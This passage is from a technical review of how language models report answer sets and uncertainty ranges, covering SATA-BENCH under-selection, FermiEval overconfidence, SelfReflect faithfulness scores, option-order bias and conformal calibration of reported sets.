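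| Model | Released | Exact sets | Listed options that are correct | Correct options that are listed | Average excess (+) or shortfall (−) in options | Sets with the right number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 45.5% |
| Grok 3 Think | February 2025 | 39.7% | 83.9% | 86.3% | +0.06 | 44.2% |
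| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 22.1% |
| Crowd workers | | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-set rate of the 27 models. "Grok 3 Think" is the benchmark's name for a beta version of the smaller Grok 3 mini. No SATA-BENCH scores seem to exist for models released in 2026.

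Most of the options that the models listed were correct, but most models listed too few. Llama 3.1 70B listed about one too few per question. Its lists had 4 percentage points fewer errors than GPT-4.1's but included 25 points fewer of the correct options, a trade that few users would want. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Think and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not noticeably under-select on average, but they still often got the number wrong, because their lists were too long on some questions and too short on others. GPT-4.1's lists were too long or too short by an average of 0.85 options.

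Models under-selected most on questions with many correct options. Averaged over all the models, the lists were 1.71 options short in biomedicine and 1.00 short in law, and questions in both fields have more than five correct options on average. For news and toxic language, where questions have about two and a half correct options, the lists were less than 0.1 options short.

Some of these omissions may be disagreements about borderline labels. The original labels for toxic language, for example, came from applying a cut-off to an automatic classifier's scores. Xu and colleagues had annotators review every question and dropped any the annotators didn't agree on, which should limit the problem.

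### Telling the model how many answers to find

Xu and colleagues also tried other prompts on three of the models. The table gives the averages.

| Prompt | Exact sets | Average shortfall in options |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.0% | 0.25 |
| With five worked examples | 28.4% | 0.42 |
| Consider each option in turn | 30.5% | 0.64 |
| Consider each option in turn, with worked examples | 30.9% | 0.48 |
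| State the average number of correct options in the benchmark | 27.3% | 0.40 |
| State the number of correct options for this question | 54.0% | 0.08 |

Models listed fewer answers when prompted to go through the options one by one. But as printed, that prompt and the prompts with worked examples start by telling the model to "choose the best answer" from four candidates, while the standard prompt says to choose all correct answers. That wording may have made the lists shorter, so the results don't show that considering each option separately is a bad idea.

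Telling the models how many answers were correct raised the exact-set rate by 21 points. This suggests that on many questions the models had ranked the options correctly but included too many or too few of them. Users who don't know the answers rarely know how many there are, so the result is more useful for diagnosing errors than for writing prompts.

The models still failed on 46% of questions when they knew how many options were correct. In another test, Xu and colleagues split each question into several, each with one of the correct options and all the wrong ones. The models answered every part correctly for only 45.5% of the original questions. So on roughly half of the questions, the models couldn't reliably tell the correct options from the wrong ones, and no advice about how many options to choose would have produced an exact set.

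### Thresholds leave out correct options too

The main SATA-BENCH results also include seven small open models whose sets came from a probability threshold. These models gave exactly the correct set on 2% to 15% of questions, far less often than most models that wrote their own lists. The results don't allow a fair comparison of the two methods, because the thresholded models had at most 14 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Xu and colleagues used thresholds because these small models often failed to write their lists in the required format. They chose each threshold on 100 questions to maximize the overlap with the correct set, not to reach a coverage target.

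The same seven models allow a fairer comparison between ways of using probabilities. Besides the threshold, Xu and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, and tested their own method, Choice Funnel. It works as follows:

1. Show the model the options and read off the probability of each letter, after correcting for the model's general preference for certain letters.
2. Move the most probable option from the list to the set.
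3. After the first pick, add "None of the above" to the list.
4. Ask again with the remaining options, and stop when the model picks "None of the above" or gives its pick a probability above 90%.

The paper's prose reverses the 90% rule, describing it as stopping when the probability falls too low. The version above follows the printed algorithm and fits the reason given for the rule, which is that correct options share the probability while several remain, so a very high value suggests that only one is left.

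| Exact-set rate | Threshold | Yes-or-no questions | Choice Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | 3.0% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.3% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Choice Funnel had the highest exact-set rate with all seven models, and needed about a third as many calls to the model as the yes-or-no questions. But its lists still left out many correct options. With Llama 3.1 8B, they included only 56% of the correct options. When Xu and colleagues removed the 90% rule and stopped only when the model chose "None of the above", the lists included 86%. The share of listed options that were correct fell from 79% to 69%, and the exact-set rate hardly changed. Removing the rule therefore suits users who care most about coverage.

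Newer systems have the same trouble with thresholds. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three "decision models" (including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions), which return a probability for each option instead of text. One question asked the models to choose every passage that helps determine whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. The passages with the two birth dates are both necessary, but all three models gave more than 90% to Rubin's and less than 10% to Sharapova's.

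Across three datasets, the models ranked every correct option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of lists. Even the best single threshold, chosen using the correct answers, gave exactly the correct set for only 34% to 64% of questions. For lists of ten options, that threshold was between 2% and 8%, so low that few users would think of it. Asking yes-or-no questions gave worse results in eight of nine comparisons, unlike with Phi-3 and Qwen.

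Munot also gave the models five identical copies of one correct option. The probabilities of the most and least probable copies differed by 17 to 79 percentage points on average, and two of the models nearly always favoured the first copy on two of the datasets. An option can therefore fall below a threshold because of its position, so replacing a written list with a threshold on these probabilities would not fix under-selection.

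### A short list can come from accurate probabilities

SATA-BENCH tests whether a model finds all the correct options when asked which options are correct. Asking which options *could* be correct sets a lower threshold for including an option.

Suppose a question has eight options, and a model assigns two of them a 90% chance of being correct, two a 40% chance and the other four a 10% chance. If these probabilities are accurate, three options are correct on average. If the model lists every option above 50%, it lists only two. Its list is then one option short, 90% of the listed options are correct, and the list includes 60% of the correct options. Llama 3.1 70B's results are almost the same.

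Such a model has not misjudged its uncertainty. If asked for every option that might be correct, it could list four options or all eight. A model can therefore select too few answers on SATA-BENCH and still report sound sets when only one answer is correct and the model is uncertain which. A model may also find every true label in a text but be far too confident about a fact it has only partly learned.

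### Ranges that miss the answer

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduce FermiEval, which uses estimation questions from Science Olympiad, a science competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, here 10¹³. The model gives the lowest and highest exponents of a range that should contain the answer with a given probability, such as 99%. A range from 11 to 14 is a prediction set with four members, only one of which can be right.

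The main test used 500 questions and three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model. The Grok model is Grok-3-mini in the paper's text but a version of Grok 4 Fast in its results. On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Epstein and colleagues also tried targets of 90%, 95% and 99.8%, and coverage stayed roughly the same.

To score a range, they use the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width. If the range runs from L to U and the accepted error rate is ε, the score is

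(U − L) + (2/ε) × (distance from the answer to the range).

The distance is zero if the range contains the answer, and lower scores are better. Suppose the answer is 13 and the model gives a 99% range from 9 to 11. The width is 2 and the range misses by 2, so the score is 2 + 200 × 2 = 402. A range from 9 to 13 would score 4. Extending one end by one power adds 1 to the width, but it lowers the expected score if the chance that the answer lies beyond that end is above ε/2, which is 0.5% for a 99% range.

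The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. Epstein and colleagues made the thresholded sets by applying cumulative thresholding to the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer.

| Target | Coverage, reported | Coverage, thresholded | Score, reported | Score, thresholded | Score, reported with conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
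| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

With 500 questions, each coverage figure has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so GPT-4o-mini's ranges did not clearly improve when the target rose from 90% to 99%. The misses were also large. At the 99% target, 36% of the ranges missed the correct answer, and each power of ten between a range and the correct answer adds 200 points to the score. The score of 237.6 therefore implies that the average miss was about three powers of ten, a factor of 1,000, although a few extreme answers may account for much of this.

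The thresholded sets contained the answer much more often but scored worse at the 90% target, so some of that coverage came from the sets being wider. The prompts also differed, since the model could reason briefly before writing a range but had to give only a number when Epstein and colleagues read its probabilities.

The conformal correction measures how far the answers to the calibration examples lie outside the reported ranges. It then widens every range by the same amount at both ends, enough to reach the target. After this correction, all three models came close to their targets, and their scores improved on average by 25% at the 90% target and by 59% at the 99% target. The drawback is that easy questions get as much extra width as hard ones.

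### Ranges from newer models

Several studies asked for similar ranges. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used numbers from later news, such as the number of deaths in a plane crash. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for population statistics. *CausalDS* (2026) had data-science agents estimate causal effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) had models predict the results of economics studies from the studies' published plans.

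| Source and date | Models | Target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | 11, including Gemini 3.1 Pro (79.1%), GPT-5.4 (75.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (73.6%) | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues, April 2026 | 11, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| *CausalDS*, July 2026 | 12 | 95% | 39% overall |
| Vivalt, November 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% |
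| Vivalt, November 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% |

The five newer models in Vivalt's test are the exception, since none of them fell short of 80% by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.1 did, which suggests that newer models are better at this task. The task may also be unusually favourable, because the models had detailed study plans and instructions to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and random variation in the study's sample. Results for 80% ranges are also weak evidence of how the same models would handle 99% ranges.

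The very low coverage that Hobor and colleagues found may be partly due to wording. In one prompt, they ask for the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, with "a 95% confidence interval". A model could take this to mean the margin of error of a large survey, which is narrow, but the researchers wanted the model's own uncertainty. Their conformal correction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. They report that the ranges had to become two to five times as wide, but their formula implies four to ten times.

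Stating a coverage level does have some effect on ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko found that models widened their ranges as the target rose from 80% to 95%, though not by enough. Asking for 90% coverage instead of not specifying a level raised GPT-5.4's actual coverage from 68% to 75% and Opus 4.6's from 67% to 74%. Stating a level is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranges will reach that level.

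Ranges that are too narrow can still be informative if they are wider for harder questions. Vivalt found that wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, as did Qin and Andriushchenko. The link was weak in *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test in which older models wrote out whole probability distributions for real-world statistics.

### Why the sets are too narrow

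Epstein and colleagues propose that a model neglects the tails of its own distribution, the unlikely values at either end. In their account, the model has a full distribution for the answer, but on each request it uses only a randomly placed slice that holds a share β of the probability. It then gives a range as if that slice were the whole distribution. A range that covers 1 − ε of the slice covers only β(1 − ε) of the full distribution, so coverage can't exceed β, however high the target is.

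GPT-4o-mini's 64% coverage at the 99% target would put β at about 0.65. With that β, the account predicts 58% coverage at the 90% target and 61% at the 95% target. The measured values were 63% and 59%, which roughly fit both the account and the simpler idea that the target doesn't affect the model's ranges. The higher coverage of the thresholded sets is better evidence for the account, because it suggests that the model's probabilities were more spread out than its written ranges.

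The account also implies that repeated requests would help. If the slice moves at random, a user could collect many ranges and take a low quantile of their lower ends and a high quantile of their upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct range if their assumptions hold, but they do not test the method.

Missing tails can't explain every miss, however. When Hobor and colleagues tested models on US health statistics, the median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Ranges that covered random slices of the distribution would miss on both sides, but these estimates were mostly too low. Such a model needs a better central estimate as well as a wider range.

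Epstein and colleagues also suggest that reasoning might narrow the ranges, because each line of reasoning leads towards one answer. The evidence is mixed. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not help GPT-5.1. Hobor and colleagues found wider ranges with more reasoning but no consistent gain in coverage.

Training is another possible cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues, who found that training on example answers tends to keep confidence accurate, while training that rewards preferred answers makes models overconfident. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence that models express in words to a small group of internal components, and suggests that later training may strengthen it. Both findings concern confidence in a single answer, so they only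 indirectly support training as a cause of incomplete sets.

Xu and colleagues suspect that models give short lists on SATA-BENCH because they learn mostly from questions with one correct answer. This would explain why many models stop early even when the prompt says that several options are correct. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no average shortfall, although single-answer tests were common when they came out. The crowd workers also listed too few options. The gain from telling models how many options are correct fits this explanation, but it would also fit any other reason for not knowing where to stop. A direct test would train copies of one model on different mixtures of single-answer and multiple-answer questions and compare the lengths of their lists.

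## Whether a reported set matches the model's own spread of answers

When a user asks a model the same question many times, the replies often differ. A reported set is faithful if it lists all the answers the model gives in those replies and no others. For example, if a user asks 20 times what year a bridge opened, and the model answers 1912 fourteen times and 1913 six times, the faithful set is 1912 and 1913.

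| Set the model writes | If the bridge opened in 1913 | If the bridge opened in 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| 1912, 1913 (faithful) | Contains the answer | Misses the answer |
| 1912, 1915 (unfaithful) | Misses the answer | Contains the answer |

The model never gives 1915 when asked for one answer, so a faithful set must miss it. The unfaithful set contains 1915 only because it doesn't match the answers the model gives.

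A user who only needs the set to contain the right answer can ignore faithfulness and measure coverage. But a faithful list would give in one reply much of the information that otherwise takes 20 or 50 replies to collect, such as the answer frequencies that some conformal methods use as scores.

### How SelfReflect scores a summary

It is hard to compare a written summary with dozens of free-text answers, because the wording varies so much. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, turned the comparison into a fill-in-the-blank test:

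1. Ask the model the question 50 times at temperature 1.
2. Obtain a summary, for example that the first Australian prime minister was probably Edmund Barton but could also have been Andrew Fisher or "Edmund Deakin".
3. Draw a fresh answer from the model and hide one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901".
4. Show the summary to a second model, the judge, and have it predict the hidden word. Then show it the 50 answers instead and have it predict the word again.
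5. Measure the distance between the judge's two sets of probabilities. Average it over the hidden words in 50 fresh answers to each of 1,000 questions.

In the paper's illustration, the judge gives "Barton" 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 after reading the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 after reading the samples. If the summary carried the same information as the samples, the two predictions would agree and the distance would be zero. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, agreement on every hidden word is equivalent to

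P(next answer | samples) = P(next answer | summary).

Scores are distances multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. In one example, a model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics mostly said Röntgen but sometimes said Becquerel, or Lorentz and Zeeman. A summary that names only Röntgen scores 102. Adding the other names as less likely options improves the score to 84, and mentioning Röntgen's X-rays improves it to 78. A summary that includes all the names but wrongly puts Becquerel first scores 92.

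The score ranked a good summary above one with altered facts in 98.8% of pairs. In a harder test, the worse summary was accurate but left out some options or details, and the score ranked the good one higher in 93.2% of pairs. When the researchers simply asked a model to grade the summaries, it got 47.3% of the harder pairs right.

The score has two drawbacks for judging sets. It penalises missing details, such as the X-rays, even when every option is present. It also doesn't penalise length, and Kirchhof and colleagues concede that pasting all 50 answers together would probably score very well.

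### Asking for the list, or sampling first

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 open models from 2024 and 2025 on three collections of factual questions. They asked each model to summarise all possible answers, either straight away or after reasoning. They also had each model answer each question 10 or 20 separate times, then pasted the answers into a new prompt and asked the same model to summarise them. For comparison, they scored the model's single answer as if it were a summary. The table gives some of the results.

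| Model | Plain answer | List on request | List after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model | 93 | | 96 | 86 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model | 103 | | 104 | 90 | 89 |

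For the larger models, a list written on request was never more faithful than the plain answer. For three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the list was more faithful, but only by one or two points. Summaries of 20 samples were more faithful than the plain answer for every model except the smallest. People who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B by hand scored 90, and the model scored 88 on the same questions, so there may be little room for improvement.

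The plain answer is hard to improve on when a model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions. But the pattern was the same on SimpleQA, the hardest of the collections, where the model always gave the same answer on only 18% of questions. The figures there were 95 for the plain answer, 99 for the list and 88 for the summary of ten samples.

The study found similar results for two other reasoning models, QwQ and a DeepSeek model. For these, the researchers could not switch off the reasoning and took the samples from a related Qwen model. The results are weaker evidence about self-report because the two models were describing another model's spread of answers.

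The lists written after reasoning were only weakly related to how much the samples varied. Qwen2.5 72B's list offered several options 67% of the time when its samples agreed and 85% of the time when they disagreed. The more common error was therefore to list too many options, whereas models in SATA-BENCH tended to select too few.

When asked which A-road passes through both Preston and Harrogate, the model named the A65 in seven of ten samples and the A59, which is correct, in the other three. In its list, the model said that no single road passes through both places and offered the A65 and the A683 as the closest options. The list left out the correct answer and included the A683, which the model had not named in any sample.

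Sampling first also improved coverage. By another model's count, the plain answers contained the truth on 71.3% of questions, the lists on 72.2%, the lists after reasoning on 74.1%, and the summaries of samples on 76.0%. For Qwen2.5 72B, the summaries of ten samples were also shorter than the lists after reasoning (about 180 characters versus 250), so their higher coverage did not come from longer text.

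The method needs 11 or 21 calls to the model instead of one. Computing time rises less steeply, from an average of 1.6 seconds for a plain answer to 3.7 seconds with 10 samples and 4.5 with 20, but the method may be expensive for someone who pays for each reply. In a test with Qwen2.5 72B, the score improved from 84 with 10 samples to 82 with 40, with no further improvement up to 100.

A summary can accurately reflect a model's uncertainty and still be too long to be useful. When the model was asked for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, its sampled answers varied so much that its summary named 11 awards.

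### Why a model may fail to report its spread

A model's spread of whole answers appears only across many replies, so to report it in one reply, the model would have to predict its own behaviour. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that some apparent successes at such tasks need no access to a model's internal state. In one earlier experiment, models had to predict how strongly their own internal activity favoured a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a contradicting claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only the input representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 57% of the time.

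If models estimate their own uncertainty from how a question looks, they will add plausible alternatives to their lists whenever the subject seems obscure. One question was which University of Puerto Rico campus the politician Nydia Velázquez had taught at. Qwen answered Río Piedras in all ten samples, but its list also included Mayagüez and Cayey.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn some things about themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters, and some of the models then accurately described the preferences they had learned, without any training on such descriptions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. These findings make it more likely that a model could in principle list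 its possible answers faithfully, though neither concerns such lists.

The wording of the request may also partly explain the mismatch. Kirchhof and colleagues asked for "all possible answers to this question", which a model can reasonably take as a question about the world rather than about its own answers. A model that lists three campuses has followed that instruction, even if it would name the same one every time it was asked for a single answer. A fairer test would ask the model which answers it would give if asked the question 50 times, but the study's printed prompts don't include this request.

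### Is the spread what the model believes?

Treating samples as the standard assumes that they show something about the model that its own description might get wrong. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes sampling as a common way to assign a degree of belief to a model. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer that it is about 95% confident in that answer.

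The best argument for treating agreement between samples as a model's confidence is that it predicts errors. Wang and colleagues, who compiled the 12,000 questions with one to six correct answers, measured how well several kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On questions with one correct answer, agreement between samples from Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.80, while the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.58 (chance is 0.5).

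The argument against sampling is that training can make a model repeat one answer even when it has information that favours several. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the target probabilities, which is 0.30 for those 200 calls. Across five such tasks, the error averaged 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for description.

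Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the problem worse. In a similar set of tasks, the error was 0.20 for the raw version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.54 for the tuned version. If the same thing happens with facts, a model may give 20 identical replies even when another answer is plausible. SelfReflect can't detect this because it treats the samples as correct by definition.

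These results come from a different kind of task than those of Kirchhof and colleagues, which may explain why the two seem to contradict each other. GPT-4o had the target distribution in its prompt, so it could describe that distribution without any information about its own behaviour. In another test, Jang and colleagues asked for the distribution of opinions among the American public, which a model can learn from text. Describing the distribution again gave a lower error than sampling from it (0.22 compared with 0.46). Neither task involves a model's own uncertainty about a fact.

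The coverage figures are more relevant to factual questions. If written lists included doubts that were missing from the samples, they should contain the correct answer more often than summaries of the samples do. They contained it slightly less often (74.1% compared with 76.0%), which gives no reason to prefer the lists.

Calling the spread a belief is still awkward, because lowering the temperature narrows the spread without changing anything the model has learned. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if such beliefs exist, current methods may fail to measure them. Building a set doesn't require settling this question, since conformal prediction works with any score. It is safest to describe the samples only as the answers a model gives to one prompt at one temperature.

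### A wide spread without doubt

A model can also give varied answers because several are right. Wang and colleagues compare two questions, each with 18 correct replies out of 20. The first asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol. All 18 correct replies say acetaminophen, so confidence in that answer, measured by agreement, is 0.9. The second asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Six replies say acetaminophen and twelve say ibuprofen, so confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3, although it is also correct.

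The same thing happened throughout their benchmark. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the agreement between Llama 3.1 70B's samples fell from 51% to 36%, and the confidence it stated in words also fell. Agreement fell by only 6 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 15 for the 70B model. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model having learned more of the valid answers and alternating among them.

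Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the most common one. On a mix of questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, this total separated right replies from wrong ones with a score of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for agreement. The gain is modest, and the method needs token probabilities and doesn't show which sampled answers are valid.

A list of several drugs could match the model's own spread of answers whether the model has learned that all of them are correct or is guessing. The user therefore has to know how many answers the question allows before treating a long list as a sign of doubt.

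### Option order and letter preferences

With multiple-choice questions, part of the spread may come from the order of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, had to choose which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. The model chose A in all four orders tested, so its answer changed whenever a different option was listed first. The table shows the three orders in which heat was not option A.

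| Option in position A | Probability of that option | Probability of heat |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Light | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Asking the question again in the same order doesn't remove this preference. With light in first place, 20 samples would contain "light" about 14 times and "heat" about 6 times, which looks like real doubt between the two. Even an accurate summary of those samples would include the distortion. A written list can be distorted in the same way, because the model also chooses its letters from next-token probabilities. Most measurements, however, concern single answers.

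The review in *GYROval* (2026) reports that position bias remains even when a model is told that the options are in random order or is made to reason step by step. It concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy when a provider returns only text. Strong models may need this less on easy questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's test of four models available through APIs, which detected position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors for the bias to show.

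Counting how often a model picks each letter isn't enough to tell whether its answers depend on the order of the options. *Bits or permutations?* shows that, when every option appears equally often in every position, the overall unevenness in letter choices equals the share of questions on which the answer changes with the order, multiplied by how uneven the letter choices are on those questions. If a model leans towards A on some questions and D on others, the letter counts can look even while many answers depend on the order.

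It is better to compare the sets for each question:

1. Ask for the set with the options in their original order.
2. Move every option down one place, with the last going to the top, and ask again. Four options need four orders for each to appear once in every position.
3. Translate the letters back into the options' text and compare the sets.
4. Ask the same number of times without changing the order. If the sets differ just as much, ordinary random variation explains the differences.

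An option such as "none of these" should stay at the end, since its wording may depend on its position. If the order matters, a user who cares most about coverage can keep every option that appears in any of the sets, though this makes the list longer.

For sampled sets, changing the order of the options requires no extra samples, because 20 samples can be split into five for each of four orders. This works better than taking only the top answer from each order. When the effect of position is averaged out over the three orders in the table, Phi-3-mini favours the right answer, heat, with a probability of 0.40 against about 0.2 for each of the others. Its top answers alone would suggest complete ignorance, because each of the four orders produces a different one.

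## Improving reported sets with labelled examples or training

A user who has questions with known answers can put them in the prompt, as introspective planning does, use them to correct the model's lists, or train the model on them. Of these, only the correction guarantees coverage, and it doesn't require token probabilities. About a hundred examples are enough to start.

### How many guesses to keep

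Conformal prediction works with any score, as *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so the score can be an answer's place in a ranked list, and a model can write such a list in plain text.

Suppose a user puts 99 open questions with known answers to a model and asks for five guesses each time, most likely first.

| Place of the correct answer | Examples | Running total |
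|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 20 | 80 |
| Third | 11 | 91 |
| Not in the list | 8 | 99 |

For a 90% target, the cut-off is the ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 90th smallest place. The 81st to 91st smallest are all third place, so the user keeps the first three guesses for every new question. An 80% target needs only two guesses.

No cut-off can meet a 95% target here, because the 95th smallest place falls among the eight examples whose lists lack the correct answer. Keeping all five guesses doesn't help, because the fourth and fifth were never correct. If the model ranks every option in a closed list, some cut-off will always meet the target, but it may keep every option.

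### How many options to add

This method has the drawbacks of any fixed number of guesses. To preserve the differences in size between the model's own sets, the user can ask for two lists:

> List every option that might be correct. Then rank the remaining options from most to least likely.

The score is now the number of options the user would have to move from the second list to the first before the first list contained the correct answer. The score is 0 if the reported set already contains that answer.

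Suppose that 82 of 99 reported sets contain the correct answer, and that adding one more option would include it in another 10. The first 82 sets score 0 and the next 10 score 1, so the 90th smallest score is 1. The user therefore adds the top remaining option to every new set, which guarantees 90% coverage. If adding a second option would include the correct answer in 3 more sets, the 95th smallest score is 2, and adding two options to every new set guarantees 95% coverage.

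Longer sets stay longer than shorter ones, but every singleton becomes a pair, so a robot would always have to ask for help. One way to avoid this is to calibrate singletons and longer sets separately. The table splits the same 99 examples this way.

| Reported set | Examples | Contain the answer | Rescued by one more option | Score needed for 90% | Options to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option | 49 | 45 | 1 | 45th smallest | 0 |
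| Two options | 50 | 37 | 9 | 46th smallest | 1 |

The singletons can now stay as they are, and the guarantee applies to each group separately. The robot can act on a singleton and expect to be right at least 90% of the time, which the basic method does not offer. The average set has 2.0 options, compared with 2.5 if the user adds one to every set. But with groups this small, one more wrong singleton would have meant adding an option to every singleton. The user also has to choose the groups before looking at the results.

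The same method can shorten sets that are too cautious. The model would also rank the options inside its set, and the score would be negative when the lowest-ranked options could be removed without losing the answer. Epstein and colleagues' correction for FermiEval similarly moves both ends of every range by the same amount.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes an earlier method for open questions, which samples answers one at a time, rejects some, and adds the rest to a set. Labelled examples determine when to stop. The add-on method needs only one reply per question, but it depends on the model to rank the leftover options sensibly. The guarantee holds even if the ranking is poor, but the user may then have to add many options.

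### What breaks the guarantee

As with thresholded sets, the guarantee can fail when the questions or the model's settings change. It can also fail when the prompt, the order of the options or the model version changes, because the coverage theorem in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* requires both the questions and the model's generated candidates to be exchangeable. Adding one option to each list may no longer be enough, so the user has to recalibrate after any such change.

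Reusing the calibration examples also breaks the guarantee. If someone tries ten prompts on the 99 examples and keeps the one with the best lists, that prompt will probably do worse on new questions. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) avoids this by tuning the method on one group of questions, setting the cut-off on a second and measuring coverage on a third. For the same reason, worked examples in the prompt should not come from the calibration set.

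For open questions, somebody also has to decide whether "JFK" matches "John F. Kennedy". The feasibility paper counts an answer as correct if its automatically measured similarity to the reference answer passes a threshold. Its guarantee therefore covers similar answers, some of which may be wrong.

Even when the method's assumptions hold, a cut-off chosen using 99 examples to give 90% coverage has up to a 6% chance of giving less than 85% coverage in the long run, according to Angelopoulos and Bates's formula.

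### The lowest error rate that a list allows

The 8 lists without the correct answer limit the ranking example in the same way that missing answers limit sampled sets. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* calls this limit the minimum risk level. For n calibration examples, it estimates this as

(number of examples with no correct candidate) / (n + 1).

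This gives 8/100, or 8%, but the paper's own rule for choosing a cut-off is slightly stricter. It allows for the possibility that the new question also lacks a correct candidate, so it requires

(number of examples that the sets miss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The lowest error rate that satisfies this is 9/100, or 9%. This matches the ranking example, where 91% is the highest target that still has a cut-off. The theorem's stated guarantee covers an error rate of 8.5%, but no cut-off satisfies the rule at that rate. The difference hardly matters with many examples. The paper calibrates on about 2,000 questions per collection, so the difference there is about 0.05 percentage points.

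The paper tested the limit on six question collections with five open models, drawing 20 replies to each question. Coverage usually fell short of the target when the requested error rate was below the limit, and stayed close to the target or exceeded it when the rate was above the limit. Drawing more replies lowered the limit, but each additional reply helped less. A looser standard for matching the reference answer also lowered the limit, without improving the answers.

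On hard questions, a lack of correct answers among the model's replies can severely limit coverage. Azizi had Qwen3-8B reword each question in five ways, drew ten answers to each version, and grouped answers with the same meaning. On SimpleQA, only 36.7% of the test questions had a correct answer among the 50 replies. The sets were built to cover 90% of questions but covered only that 36.7%. In the main test, coverage equalled the share of questions with a correct reply in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question collection, and reached 90% in only two.

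A larger model raised the ceiling only a little. Across all six collections, the share of questions with a correct answer among the 50 replies was 61.1% for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. On SimpleQA, the larger model's share was only 36.6%.

A user who can't raise the limit can have the system warn that the answer may be missing. Azizi trained a detector that adds this warning to a set, and counted it as a success whenever none of the 50 replies was correct. By this measure, average coverage was 92.4%. But the system attached the warning to 46% of questions, and on average only 57% of the warnings were justified. The warnings do not change ordinary coverage, which is the relevant measure for users who want an actual answer.

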